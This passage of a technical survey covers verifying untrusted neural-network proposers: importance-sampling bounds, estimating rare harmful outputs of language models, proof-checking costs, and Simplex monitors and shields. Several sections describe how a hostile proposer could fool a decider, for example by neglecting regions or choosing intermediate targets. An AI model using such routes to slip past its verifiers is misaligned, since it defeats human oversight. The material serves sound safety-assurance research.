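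For text, the limit on a response's weight depends on whether the models are mixed per token or per response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) mixes the target model into the proposal at each token. With a 10% share per token, a 50-token response keeps at least 0.1^50 of its target probability, so the limit on its weight is 10^50. To keep the limit at 10, trusted code has to choose one model at the start of each response to write all of it, with the same 10% share for the target model.

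Even an ideal proposal cannot reduce the 3,000 draws needed to show that harm is absent if the decider can only test outcomes one by one and has no information about where harm may lie. If the target's outcomes are divided into 1,000 groups with a probability of 10^−3 each, the proposal must give at least one group a probability of 10^−3 or less, because its probabilities add up to 1. If the harm is in that group, a run with noticeably fewer than 3,000 draws misses it more than 5% of the time. A good network can still speed up the discovery of harm a millionfold.

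Knowledge about the structure of failures removes this limit. Suppose two conditions, such as speed and the slipperiness of a road, vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and raising either one never turns a crash into a safe outcome. If a car passes a test at (0.9996, 0.9996), it is also safe whenever both values are lower. This happens with probability 0.9996², or about 0.9992, so the probability of a crash is at most about 0.0008. This one well-chosen test gives a tighter bound than 3,000 random ones. A hostile proposer may suggest a test such as (0.1, 0.1), which only gives a bound of 0.99, but it cannot produce a false bound.

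Arief and colleagues used this property in 2021 to simulate rare failures of black-box systems, including self-driving software. They train a network to mark a dangerous region, then adjust its threshold until the region contains everything that safe tests have not cleared. Because the network's parameters are known, an optimiser can find the most probable points in the region, and the method centres its proposal distribution on them. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of the whole region, which cannot be smaller than the probability of failure. The guarantee depends on the assumption that worse conditions never make the system safer, which becomes part of the trusted base.

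Other structural assumptions are harder to check. Engineers often centre the proposal on the single most likely failure. Li and colleagues refined this approach and estimated a probability of 5 × 10^−203 from 100,000 simulated paths. Their guarantees require one failure point to dominate all others, a condition they describe as hard to verify in high dimensions. A hostile proposer could present a minor failure as the dominant one, recreating the earlier example with two forms of harm.

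### Upper bounds from exact samples

In 2015 Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams introduced *bidirectional Monte Carlo*, which obtains an upper bound by running importance sampling in reverse. Write the target as g(x)/Z, where the decider can compute g(x) but not the total Z = Σ g(x). The average of g(x)/q(x) under the proposal q is at most Z, so Markov's inequality gives a lower bound on Z, as before. Now suppose the decider also has one exact draw from the target and computes the inverse ratio v = q(x)/g(x). Its expected value is

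Σ [g(x)/Z] · [q(x)/g(x)] = (1/Z) Σ q(x) ≤ 1/Z

where the sums cover the outcomes with g(x) > 0. By Markov's inequality, v is below 20/Z with 95% confidence, so Z is below 20/v. The published method passes through a series of intermediate distributions in both directions, which brings the two bounds closer together. A bad proposal moves them apart but does not invalidate either.

The exact draw is difficult to obtain unless the data are simulated. If we draw the hidden values from the prior and then draw data from the model given those values, the hidden values are an exact draw from the posterior for those data. Real data come with no such draw, so Grosse, Ancha and Roy proposed in 2016 to test samplers on simulated data that resemble the real data. This test measures how well a sampler works on similar problems, and someone has to judge how similar they are.

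For the probability of harm, the exact draw would have to be a harmful outcome, sampled according to the relative probabilities of all harmful outcomes. Someone who hopes to show that harm is absent has no such draw. In the first example, such a draw would have an inverse ratio of 10^−9 and would prove only that the probability of harm is below 2 × 10^10.

### Testing whether a chain has converged

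Users of Markov chain Monte Carlo often start several chains in different places and check whether they agree. If the proposals almost never enter the harmful region, all the chains agree and all of them miss it. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel proved in 2011 that no fast general test can solve this problem, under standard conjectures about computation. They considered a chain described by a program for one step, and asked whether it is close to its stationary distribution by time t or still far from it at a constant multiple of t. The difficulty depends on what the user already knows:

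- If the chain is known to converge reasonably fast and the starting state is fixed, the question is at least as hard as every problem in a class called *statistical zero knowledge*. This class includes problems that cryptographers rely on being hard.
- If the chain is known to converge reasonably fast but the answer must hold for every starting state, the question is as hard as showing that a logical formula has no satisfying setting.
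- Without any assurance about the speed of convergence, it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Despite these results, a mathematician can still analyse a particular chain. If trusted code enforces a limit M on the weights of independent proposals, the bound (1 − 1/M)ⁿ holds and no test is needed. Bhatnagar and colleagues also showed that in the first case both answers have short interactive proofs. A sufficiently powerful proposer could therefore prove to the decider that a chain has converged, and the decider could check that proof instead of relying on samples.

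### Evidence from rare failures of neural networks

Researchers have tested learned proposals on failures whose probabilities they could establish by other means. The proposers in these experiments were designed to find failures, so the results show how well the method works with an honest network.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often small language models, given random inputs, would rank a particular token first. They established the true probabilities, between 10^−9 and 10^−5, with about 4.3 billion samples, and then limited each method to 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling methods, which used the model's gradients to find inputs likely to produce the rare output, did best, ahead of methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations without finding any example of that output.

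Estimates of exactly zero were common enough that Wu and Hilton fitted a curve to turn the raw estimates into positive ones. They could do this because they knew the true probabilities of other tokens, which a user looking for an unknown failure would not know. They also described a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, so importance sampling would almost certainly return zero. Treating the hash as random gives a sensible estimate of 2^−256, but that assumption would fail if someone had built in an exception.

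Angell and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for harmful responses to 313 fixed questions. The model's most probable response was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but after 10,000 random responses per question, 74% of the questions had produced at least one harmful response. To estimate the probability of a harmful response more efficiently, they added a vector to the model's internal activations that made harmful responses more likely, then reweighted the results. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

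The comparison left out questions for which direct sampling had found no harm, so it does not show how often the method misses harm too rare for direct sampling to find. For those questions, 10,000 clean responses justify only an upper bound of 0.0003 on the probability of harm. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a question. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated the probability of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 at 5 × 10^−12. For a paraphrase, the estimate was 0.0015, which is 300 million times higher.

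Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as 10^−9 by training an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. In most cases the event was a chosen word appearing in a short text, because the model's next-token probabilities then give a precise reference value. For 60 events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, each estimate needed only 128 draws after training. On average, 95% of the estimates for an event were within a factor of about 15 of the truth. Markov's inequality limits only overestimates, to a factor of 20 at the same 95% level, so the two-sided factor of 15 is an empirical finding about these proposals. The saving in draws was 2,090-fold when the event required three words in a fixed order, but at most 196-fold when they could appear in any order. When any order was allowed, the proposal had to cover every ordering, and any ordering it neglected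 could receive a huge weight.

In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues gave an existing method based on Markov chains 1.38 times the computing budget of their own. The existing method recorded no hits for events with probabilities below about 10^−5. This result was falsely reassuring, because all of these events had known, positive probabilities.

Another approach replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. Webb and colleagues score each input by how close it comes to a violation, keep the highest-scoring share, and use Metropolis-Hastings moves to refill the sample around the survivors. If each of six rounds keeps a tenth of the inputs and those kept in the last round are violations, the estimated probability is 10^−6. The method needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to a failure, and a secret phrase that triggers bad behaviour only when complete doesn't provide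 one. Webb and colleagues also stop the search and report zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used such a series of events to estimate how often prompts cause excessively long or repetitive responses. They applied it to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs no access to a model's internals, but it uses another language model's token embeddings to define the distribution of prompts. That second model is therefore part of the trusted base. If it were hostile, its embeddings could make dangerous prompts extremely rare in that distribution, and no amount of sampling would correct this. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour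 occurs in real use.

### Where these guarantees fall on the verifier scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10. The middle column below gives their definitions, and the examples show how these apply to the methods in this section and earlier ones.

| Level | What the verifier provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | An informal opinion |
| 1–3 | Tests: ad hoc, standardised, or randomly varied | A fixed list of dangerous questions |
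| 4–5 | Automated search for failures, without or with access to internal states | A network that hunts for failures |
| 6 | Coverage of every input in the limit | Importance sampling with a positive proposal |
| 7 | The same, with the search directed at likely failures | A learned proposal that covers the target |
| 8 | A formula for what remains uncovered after a finite time | A defensive mixture with the 3/n rule |
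| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure | A barrier function checked by a solver |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check | A barrier function checked by hand |

The 3/n rule comes close to Level 9, but a 95% bound can be wrong in one run out of 20, while Level 9 requires the true probability never to exceed the stated value. More draws can reduce this chance of error. About 13,800 draws from the target without a failure rule out a probability above 10^−3 with a one-in-a-million chance of error. The lower bound from Markov's inequality is not on the scale because it shows only that the probability of failure is at least some value, so a decider can use it to reject a system but not to approve one.

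The ARIA programme later set its minimum below the Level 8 that Dalrymple and colleagues wanted for strong guarantees. In the updated thesis, Dalrymple widened the programme's machine-learning work from sound bounds to Levels 7 to 9, and accepted estimates that are correct only in the limit, provided they incorporate adversarial training. Such training helps to the extent that the adversary finds the failures that matter. A verifier whose search settled on the proposal from the first example would meet the definition of Level 7 and still report no harm in all but one in a million runs.

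## When the cost becomes prohibitive

Every candidate costs something to generate and check, including the ones that the decider rejects. Suppose that generating a candidate costs c, checking it costs v, and the decider accepts a share a of all candidates. An accepted candidate then takes 1/a attempts on average, so it costs (c + v)/a. If a trusted method can produce an acceptable answer at a cost of T, the network saves money only when

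a > (c + v)/T

Suppose generating a candidate takes c = 1 unit of work, checking it takes v = 10, and producing an answer by the trusted method takes T = 10,000. The break-even acceptance rate is then (c + v)/T = 11/10,000, or 0.11%. At an acceptance rate of 1%, the network and checker need 1,100 units on average per accepted answer, about a ninth of what the trusted method needs. At 0.01% they need 110,000, and the user would do better without the network. Checking accounts for most of the work, so even if generating candidates took none, the rate would have to exceed 0.1%.

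Training uses a fixed amount of additional resources. If it takes 10 million of the same units, a network with a rate of 1% saves 8,900 units per answer, so the total savings exceed the amount used in training after about 1,124 answers.

The acceptance rate must be measured over repeated attempts at the same task. A network that always solves one problem in a thousand and never solves the others has an average rate of 0.1%, but retrying the unsolved problems achieves nothing. A hostile proposer can hold the rate at zero, so the decider should switch to the trusted method after a set number of attempts. Here a limit of 909 attempts keeps the worst case to twice the cost of the trusted method. Where no trusted method exists, as with an open problem in mathematics, T becomes the most the user is willing to pay.

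### How many draws a poor fit requires

For a decider that corrects samples, the acceptance rate depends on how well the proposal fits the target. Let w be the importance weight and L the KL divergence, which is the average of ln w under the target. The rule that importance sampling needs about e^L draws rests on two bounds that Chatterjee and Diaconis proved. With n = e^(L + t) draws, the average error of the estimate is at most

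‖f‖ · [e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln w > L + t/2)]

Here f is the quantity that the user wants to average, ‖f‖ is its root mean square under the target, and P is a probability under the target. With only n = e^(L − t) draws, the mean weight, which should be close to 1, reaches 1 − δ with probability at most

e^(−t/2) + P(ln w ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ)

The theorem assumes independent draws from a fixed proposal that covers the target. Its bounds are informative only if ln w is close to L for most samples from the target. If ln w typically differs from L by s, the logarithm of the required number of draws differs from L by at most a few multiples of s.

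Markov's inequality explains why fewer draws fail. The weights average 1 under the proposal, so the proposal produces an outcome with a weight above e^(L − t/2) with probability at most e^(−(L − t/2)). In e^(L − t) draws, the chance of seeing any such outcome is at most e^(−t/2). But if ln w clusters around L, nearly all of the target's probability lies on those outcomes, so the run will probably miss nearly all of it.

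More draws succeed because outcomes with weights above e^(L + t/2) hold little of the target's probability. Without those outcomes, the weights are small enough, compared with the number of draws, to keep the random error below ‖f‖e^(−t/4).

Sanz-Alonso reached a similar limit by measuring information. The weights on n draws can diverge from equal weights by at most ln n nats, which happens when one draw has all the weight. A thousand draws can therefore represent a mismatch of at most 6.9 nats.

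Without the clustering assumption, the exponential of the divergence can be far smaller than the number of draws needed. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, the proposal gives N outcomes equal probability, while the target puts about half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. For N = 1,000,000, the divergence is 6.2 nats and its exponential is 500, but it takes about a million draws for the decider to receive the outcome that has half the target's probability.

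Divergences add up across tokens, so small differences at each token become a large difference over a long text. If the target gives each of two tokens a probability of 50% and the proposal gives them 40% and 60%, the mismatch is about 0.02 nats. Over 500 tokens, an average mismatch of this size gives L = 10, which requires e^10, or about 22,000, draws. If the proposal gives 29% and 71% instead, the mismatch is about 0.1 nats per token, so L is 50 and the required number of draws is about 5 × 10^21.

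Both figures are rough. When the mismatch consists of many small, independent differences, the variance of ln w is about 2L, so s is about 4.5 in the first case and 10 in the second. In the first case, a careful user might want e^14.5 draws (about two million) instead of 22,000. In the second, even the favourable figure of e^40 is about 2 × 10^17 complete texts, which nobody could generate.

Rejection sampling takes no less computation, because its constant M, an upper limit on the weights, is at least e^L. Speculative decoding avoids the exponential computation, but only because the large model supplies the correct probabilities for every token.

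The usual effective sample size implies that more draws are needed than the divergence does, because it depends on the mean squared weight. Suppose the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin. Then e^L is about 3,700, but the mean squared weight is about 2.8 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis used this example to argue that variance calculations can greatly overestimate the number of draws needed for accuracy.

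Large problems don't always have large divergences. One example is a target that gives equal probability to every route across a square grid from the bottom left corner to the top right, moving only up or right. A simple proposal chooses each step by coin toss until the route reaches the top or right edge, after which only one continuation is possible. On a grid of 10,000 by 10,000, each route has 20,000 steps, yet e^L is only about 44, because the two distributions differ only in how early the routes tend to reach the edge. Li and colleagues found a similar result for rare events. If one failure point dominates and the boundary around it is smooth, a proposal shaped to that boundary needs only a bounded number of draws, however rare the failure becomes.

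### Measured costs in physics

The most careful measurements of how learned samplers scale come from lattice field theory, which physicists use to calculate the behaviour of quantum fields. A configuration x gives the field a value at each site of a grid, and its target probability is proportional to e^(−S(x)), where S is a known formula called the action. The proposer is often a *normalizing flow*, a network that turns random numbers into a configuration through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, a program can compute the exact probability of each output, which importance sampling and Metropolis-Hastings require.

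In *Efficient Modelling of Trivializing Maps for Lattice φ^4 Theory Using Normalizing Flows* (2021), Del Debbio, Marsh Rossney and Wilson trained flows for two-dimensional grids from 6 × 6 to 20 × 20 sites. They kept the correlation length, the distance over which the field's values remain related, at about a quarter of the grid's width. The computation needed to sample with a trained flow depended on its acceptance rate, not on the correlation length. But the number of configurations needed to train a flow to a given efficiency grew with roughly the ninth power of the correlation length. Doubling that length therefore requires about 500 times as many training configurations, whereas a conventional Markov chain typically needs four times as much computation.

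Del Debbio and colleagues found that a chain needs more steps per independent sample than its acceptance rate suggests. Across 539 trained models, the number of steps was about a^(−2.48), where a is the acceptance rate. An independent sample takes about 5 steps at 52% acceptance, about 100 at 16%, and about 1,000 at 6%. The researchers advised against extrapolating the formula to lower rates. For the break-even rule, a 16% acceptance rate in such a chain is therefore equivalent to an effective rate of about 1%. The extra steps come from long runs of rejections, which occur when the chain enters a region that the flow proposes too rarely.

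A high acceptance rate can be a sign of failure. One badly trained flow generated only fields whose values had a sum of the same sign, although both signs are equally likely in the target distribution. It had a higher acceptance rate than two correctly trained flows. If the chain had run long enough to receive a field of the missing sign, it would have accepted that field and then stayed on it for a very long time.

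Abbott, Albergo and colleagues (2022), in *Aspects of scaling and scalability for flow-based sampling of lattice QCD*, described how a fixed flow deteriorates as the grid grows. If the flow transforms each site using only its neighbourhood, and the grid is much wider than the correlation length, distant regions behave independently and their effective shares multiply. For volumes V and V₀,

ESS(V) = ESS(V₀)^(V/V₀)

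where ESS is the effective sample size as a share of the draws. A flow with a share of 90% on one volume has 19% on a volume 16 times as large and 0.1% on one 64 times as large.

Abbott and colleagues did not think this ruled out the approach, and concluded that researchers have to test scalability by experiment. The formula applies only to a flow used on the larger grid without retraining, and state-of-the-art calculations for the strong nuclear force use boxes only about 4 to 10 correlation lengths wide. The computation needed for training also varied greatly with the method. In one test, gradually increasing the number of configurations per training step, instead of gradually reducing the step size, cut the computation needed to reach a share of 20% by a factor of about 110, but only by a factor of 12 for a share of 60%. They also noted that around 2001 the measured scaling of conventional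 methods suggested that calculations with realistic particle masses would be practically impossible, until new algorithms made them feasible.

Recent experiments still show a steep decline as the grid grows. Iso and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by scale*, trained the same network architecture on three grid sizes. The effective share fell from 30% on 16 × 16 sites to 1.9% on 32 × 32 and 0.06% on 64 × 64, while the acceptance rate for whole configurations fell from 43% to 11% to 0.5%. On the largest grid, 10,240 draws gave an effective sample size of about six, and a single draw carried a third of the weight. These figures may be too favourable, because a run this short can miss the largest weights. If the log weights followed a bell curve with the variance that Iso and Wang measured, the true share would be about 4 × 10^−13.

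Much of this mismatch had little effect on the averages that physicists care about. Without correction, the samples gave the average strength of the field's magnetisation to within about 3%, but underestimated its variance by about a quarter on the two larger grids. The weights also include randomness from the intermediate steps the network takes to build a field, so the finished fields may fit the target better than the weights indicate.

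Iso and Wang therefore tried a correction that takes less computation. A Metropolis test that uses only the magnetisation still accepted 78% of proposals on the largest grid. They then ran about ten rounds of a conventional sampler on each configuration, which removed most of the fine-scale errors. The method needs the correct distribution of the magnetisation from another source. It saves computation by giving up exactness, since some bias generally remains after any finite number of rounds. An adversarial proposer could pass the test with configurations that have the right magnetisation but the wrong large-scale pattern, which the conventional sampler is slow to repair.

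### Measured costs in molecular simulation

Chemists have a stronger reason to tolerate low acceptance rates because their trusted method is so slow. Conventional molecular dynamics moves atoms in steps of about 10^−15 seconds, while a molecule may take between a millionth of a second and a second to change from one stable shape to another, according to *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators* (2026). One such change therefore takes between 10^9 and 10^15 steps. If generating and checking a candidate shape takes as much computation as ten steps, a network could break even on the fastest changes with an effective acceptance rate of one in 100 million.

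A *Boltzmann generator* is a network that proposes complete molecular shapes, which importance weights or a Metropolis test then correct. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand degrees of freedom, or around a thousand atoms at three coordinates each. Beyond this size, the proposal can't match the target closely enough because the generator has to get the whole molecule right in a single move.

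Computing the weight can also become the largest part of the computation. Some generators transform noise into a molecule by following a learned flow through continuous time. *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators* notes that this flow can become so uneven that computing an accurate probability takes too many network evaluations for importance sampling to be practical. In the break-even rule, v rises even if a does not fall.

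Published results don't always include enough information to work out how much computation a method needs. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) tested a generator on unfamiliar peptides, four and eight amino acids long, with a budget of 10,000 energy evaluations. It compared the resulting distributions with long simulations but did not report the effective sample size.

For larger molecules, researchers usually drop the correction. The *Roadmap* describes networks such as BioEmu, which generate protein shapes directly from what they learned in training and generally can't be reweighted to a chosen target. These networks are useful scientific tools, but researchers who use them have no protection if the network is untrustworthy.

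### Splitting the mismatch into stages

*Sequential Monte Carlo* avoids a single huge correction by making many small ones. It uses a series of intermediate targets that leads from the proposal to the final target, and a population of candidates that passes through them. At each stage, the decider does the following:

1. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the ratio of the new target to the previous one.
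2. It resamples the population, copying heavy candidates and dropping light ones.
3. It moves each survivor with a few Markov chain steps that leave the current target unchanged, so that identical copies spread out again.

Suppose the total mismatch is 100 nats. A single correction would take about e^100, or 3 × 10^43, draws. If 50 stages cover 2 nats each, every stage takes about e² ≈ 7.4 draws, and the total is 50e², or about 370. The total is smallest with 100 stages, at 100e, or about 270. These figures leave out the Markov chain steps and any margin for random error, and a real run would use hundreds or thousands of candidates at every stage. Even so, the number of draws no longer grows exponentially with the mismatch.

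Like the staged search for rare failures described earlier, this method needs signs of partial progress, so the decider must be able to judge a candidate before it is complete. A combination lock with ten dials has 10^10 settings, and a thief may have to try them all if the lock responds only when all ten digits are right. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief needs at most 100 trials, ten for each dial.

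Partly written text often contains useful clues about whether the finished text will satisfy its constraints. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula and colleagues (2025) applied sequential Monte Carlo to constrained text, such as database queries that must be valid. The target is a language model's own distribution, restricted or reweighted by the constraints, and the population consists of partly written texts. As the texts grow, separate programs assess whether they still fit the constraints, and resampling shifts computation towards those that do. On four tasks, including writing Python code for data science and designing molecules, the method let small open models outperform models more than eight times their size.

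The other requirement is good mixing, which means the Markov chain steps can move candidates between all the important regions at each stage. Suppose a region holds half of the final target's probability but only 0.01% of the probability at an early stage. A population of 1,000 candidates then has about a 90% chance of containing none from that region. If later steps can't cross into it, the run ends with no candidates from that half of the target, and the surviving candidates' weights look normal. A hostile network that chose the intermediate targets could cause this on purpose, so trusted code should choose them, or at least keep every important region well represented throughout.

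Bonanno, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025) measured how the computation needed for gradual correction grows in *Scaling flow-based approaches for topology sampling in SU(3) gauge theory*. They simulated a simplified theory of the strong nuclear force on a four-dimensional grid. Conventional Monte Carlo chains get stuck in this theory, but they move more freely if the grid has an open boundary. The team therefore started from configurations with an opening in the boundary and closed it gradually, with an ordinary Monte Carlo update after each small change. Each configuration kept the product of its weights from all the changes, without resampling, a method known as *annealed importance sampling*. The weights are correct at any speed because every update satisfies detailed balance for its own intermediate target, but they become more uneven if the opening is closed faster.

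The effective share of the draws followed a simple formula:

effective share ≈ exp(−k × d/m)

Here d is the number of variables the change affects, m is the number of steps, and k is a constant. With m fixed, the share falls exponentially as d grows. If m grows in proportion to d, the share stays the same and the computation per sample grows only linearly. The openings in the main test ranged from 2³ = 8 to 6³ = 216 variables. If m steps give a share of 40% for the smallest opening, the largest needs 27m steps for the same share. With only m steps, the formula gives the largest opening a share of about 2 × 10^−11.

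Bonanno and colleagues then placed learned transformations between the Monte Carlo updates, which made each step more efficient and required little training. The network proposes many small changes, and the weights correct for all of them. In chemistry, *Scalable Equilibrium Sampling with Sequential Boltzmann Generators* (2025) used sequential Monte Carlo to sample chignolin, a chain of ten amino acids that no other Boltzmann generator could handle at the time. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026) applies importance sampling to each step as a network turns noise into a molecule. The network still has to be trained separately for every molecule.

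### The cost of finding a proof

When the decider checks proofs, one valid proof is enough, so the work required does not depend on the exponential of the divergence. The work is in finding the proof, and until recently people had to do most of it by hand. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20.

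Nine of those 20 person-years went into reusable tools and libraries, and the team expected a similar kernel to take about six. At the original pace, one person verified about 435 lines of C a year, or roughly two per working day. A million-line program would have taken some 2,300 person-years, even if the effort had grown only in proportion to length. Few organisations could commit that much labour, so most software had no proofs.

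Neural networks can reduce the labor of writing proofs. People wrote the seL4 proof, which is about 200,000 lines long, at about 10,000 lines per person-year. At that rate, one person would need about nine months to write the 7,800 lines of proof about a compiler that the AI model described earlier wrote in roughly four days. Line counts from different projects are only roughly comparable, and a network may write a longer proof than necessary, but the gap would remain even after a large correction.

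Cheap attempts also make low success rates acceptable. Suppose a proof by hand would cost $1 million, while one attempt by a network costs $20, including the check. Using the network breaks even at one success in 50,000 attempts. The decider can discard the 49,999 failures without anyone reading them, whereas people could not referee that many attempts. As proofs get cheaper, the human work of writing and reviewing the specification becomes a larger share of the total cost.

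### The cost of checking a proof

A proof can also be so long that checking it is a major computation. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

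The two halves of this result need certificates of very different sizes. A colouring of the first 7,824 numbers takes one bit per number, which is less than a kilobyte, and a short program can check it almost instantly. The proof that no colouring exists for 7,825 takes almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much. Finding it took about two days on 800 processor cores, and a drive that reads 500 megabytes per second would need more than four days to read it. Heule and colleagues also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, but a user has to rebuild the full proof from it before checking.

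At this scale, checking a proof saves little or no computation over finding it. The certificate is still useful because the checker is far simpler than the programs that search for such proofs, so there is less code to trust. Heule later produced a two-petabyte proof, ten times as large, for a related colouring problem called Schur Number Five, and a formally verified checker accepted it.

The table gives rough boundaries between what takes little compute, what takes a lot, and what is infeasible. The numbers of draws are for an honest network and candidates that take little compute. The last row uses the 3/n rule for draws that all turn out harmless.

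| Task | Cheap | Costly | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | The network succeeds within a few attempts | The success rate is close to break-even | Every proof is too long to write down |
| Checking a proof | Thousands of lines | Hundreds of terabytes | More data than any computer can process |
| Correcting whole samples at once | Up to 7 nats: about 1,000 draws | 7 to 25 nats: up to 70 billion draws | Well above 25 nats |
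| Correcting samples in stages | Partial candidates give good clues and chains mix fast | Chains mix slowly | Partial candidates give no clues |
| Ruling out a harm by direct draws | Probability 10^−3: 3,000 draws | Probability 10^−9: 3 billion draws | Probability 10^−15: 3 × 10^15 draws |

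## Deciding on actions in the world

A proof is right or wrong regardless of what happens outside the computer. But if the candidate is an action, such as a steering command or an instruction to a power station, the decider has to predict its effects using a world model and check them against a formal specification of harm. It can then establish that the action meets the specification, but only on the assumption that the world behaves as the model predicts. Careful checking cannot make up for an error in the specification or the model.

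### Keeping a fallback available

A moving car cannot wait for a network to find a better suggestion, as a decider checking proofs can, so engineers keep a simpler controller ready to take over. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described in 1998, an untrusted high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A safe controller can perform basic operations, such as stopping, and a monitor decides which one is in charge. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally wanted the architecture as a safe way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems.

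The monitor only has to check that the safe controller could still prevent harm after the network's next action, without judging whether the network drives well.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the network chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. The car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s². The worst the network can do is accelerate fully. In 0.1 seconds the car then covers

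20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² ≈ 2.0 m

and reaches 20.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes

20.3² / (2 × 6) ≈ 34.3 m

The monitor therefore requires a gap of about 36.4 m. If the gap is at least that long, the network may act for another 0.1 seconds, after which the monitor repeats the calculation with the new speed and gap. If the gap is shorter, the safe controller brakes, and the previous check ensures that the car has enough room to stop. As long as the first check succeeds, the car never hits the obstacle, whatever the network proposes.

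Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s². Stopping from 20.3 m/s takes 51.5 m, so the car needs a gap of about 53.5 m. A monitor still set to 6 m/s² lets the network accelerate at a gap of 36.4 m. Even with full braking afterwards, the car hits the obstacle at about 11.7 m/s (42 km/h). The proof is valid, and a proof assistant would accept it, but its assumption about the brakes is false.

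The monitor could assume braking of 4 m/s² on every road, which would add 17 m to the required gap in dry weather. To cover ice as well, where the brakes might achieve only 1 m/s², it would have to require a gap of 208 m. A more cautious model is correct on more roads but forbids more ordinary driving.

A *shield* filters individual actions instead of switching between controllers. At a gap of 36 m on a dry road, it would block full acceleration but allow the network to hold its speed, which requires only 35.3 m. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to compute a shield from a model. A program calculates the risk of each action in each state, and the network can choose only among actions below a risk threshold. In one test, an agent crossed a slippery grid next to lava under risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. The shield kept the agent at a minimum distance from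 the lava that depended on the threshold.

### Approving a set of actions

The braking monitor is given the car's exact speed and position, but real sensors are noisy. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, showed how noise can undermine a monitor that tests proposals one at a time. If each test has a 5% chance of approving a harmful action and the tests err independently, the chance that at least one of ten harmful proposals passes is 40%, and with fifty it is 92%. This can happen even if the network is not hostile, because many systems try again after a rejection.

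Freivalds's test has a similar problem with repeated attempts, but its decider can run more rounds with little computation, whereas a monitor can't always get more evidence from its sensors. Wan and colleagues have the decider work out the whole set of actions it will allow before the network chooses. If that set has a 99% chance of containing no unsafe action, the network has at most a 1% chance of carrying one out, however many proposals it makes. Wan and colleagues proved that controlling the error of the whole set is necessary and sufficient for a limit on this risk that holds for every network, including one with access to the true state and the sensor errors.

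If the decider computes the set without any random steps, the probability of harm over a whole run is at most

Γ + η

Here Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the range the decider allows for, and η is the remaining risk in the design, including the fallback. Neither term depends on the network, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the safety analysis, provided it can operate the machine only through the decider. But the state estimate needs care. If the decider tracks 13 quantities, each with its own 95% interval, and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are correct only 51% of the time.

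Some uncertainty is impossible to remove by calculation. At a gap of 52 m, the car may accelerate on a dry road, but on a wet road it has to brake. Let α be the probability that the monitor wrongly allows acceleration on a wet road, and β the probability that it wrongly forbids it on a dry one. Let δ be the total variation distance between the sensor readings on the two roads. Wan and colleagues proved that

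α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the sensors cannot distinguish the roads at all, δ is 0. A monitor that makes the dangerous error at most 1% of the time must forbid acceleration at least 99% of the time on dry roads. Even with δ = 0.9, the two error rates add up to at least 10%. The designer can fit a better sensor or restrict the car to actions that are safe on both roads.

### Experiments with shields

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents runtime enforcement as a practical complement to design-time checks, because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible. In recent experiments, shields prevented many accidents, but a substantial number still occurred.

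*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a shield on robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements. The share of episodes with a collision fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. On a narrower measure, which counts only recorded contact between the robot and the hazard, it fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 29.4% to 50.4%, but the shield had no clear effect on the overall completion rate, which includes tasks completed with a collision.

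The drone results in *Aero-VPA* (2026) show how a fallback can cause accidents. Without a shield, the drone crashed on 27 of 36 missions and succeeded on 7. With the first version of the shield, it crashed on 11 and succeeded on 12. But 10 of those 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone, whether backing away from an obstacle, nudging the drone aside or holding its position. Only two of the 10 were collisions with obstacles in the camera's view, while four were with obstacles beside the camera and four with obstacles behind it. A revised shield reduced the crashes to 9, but the shield was in control during 7 of them.

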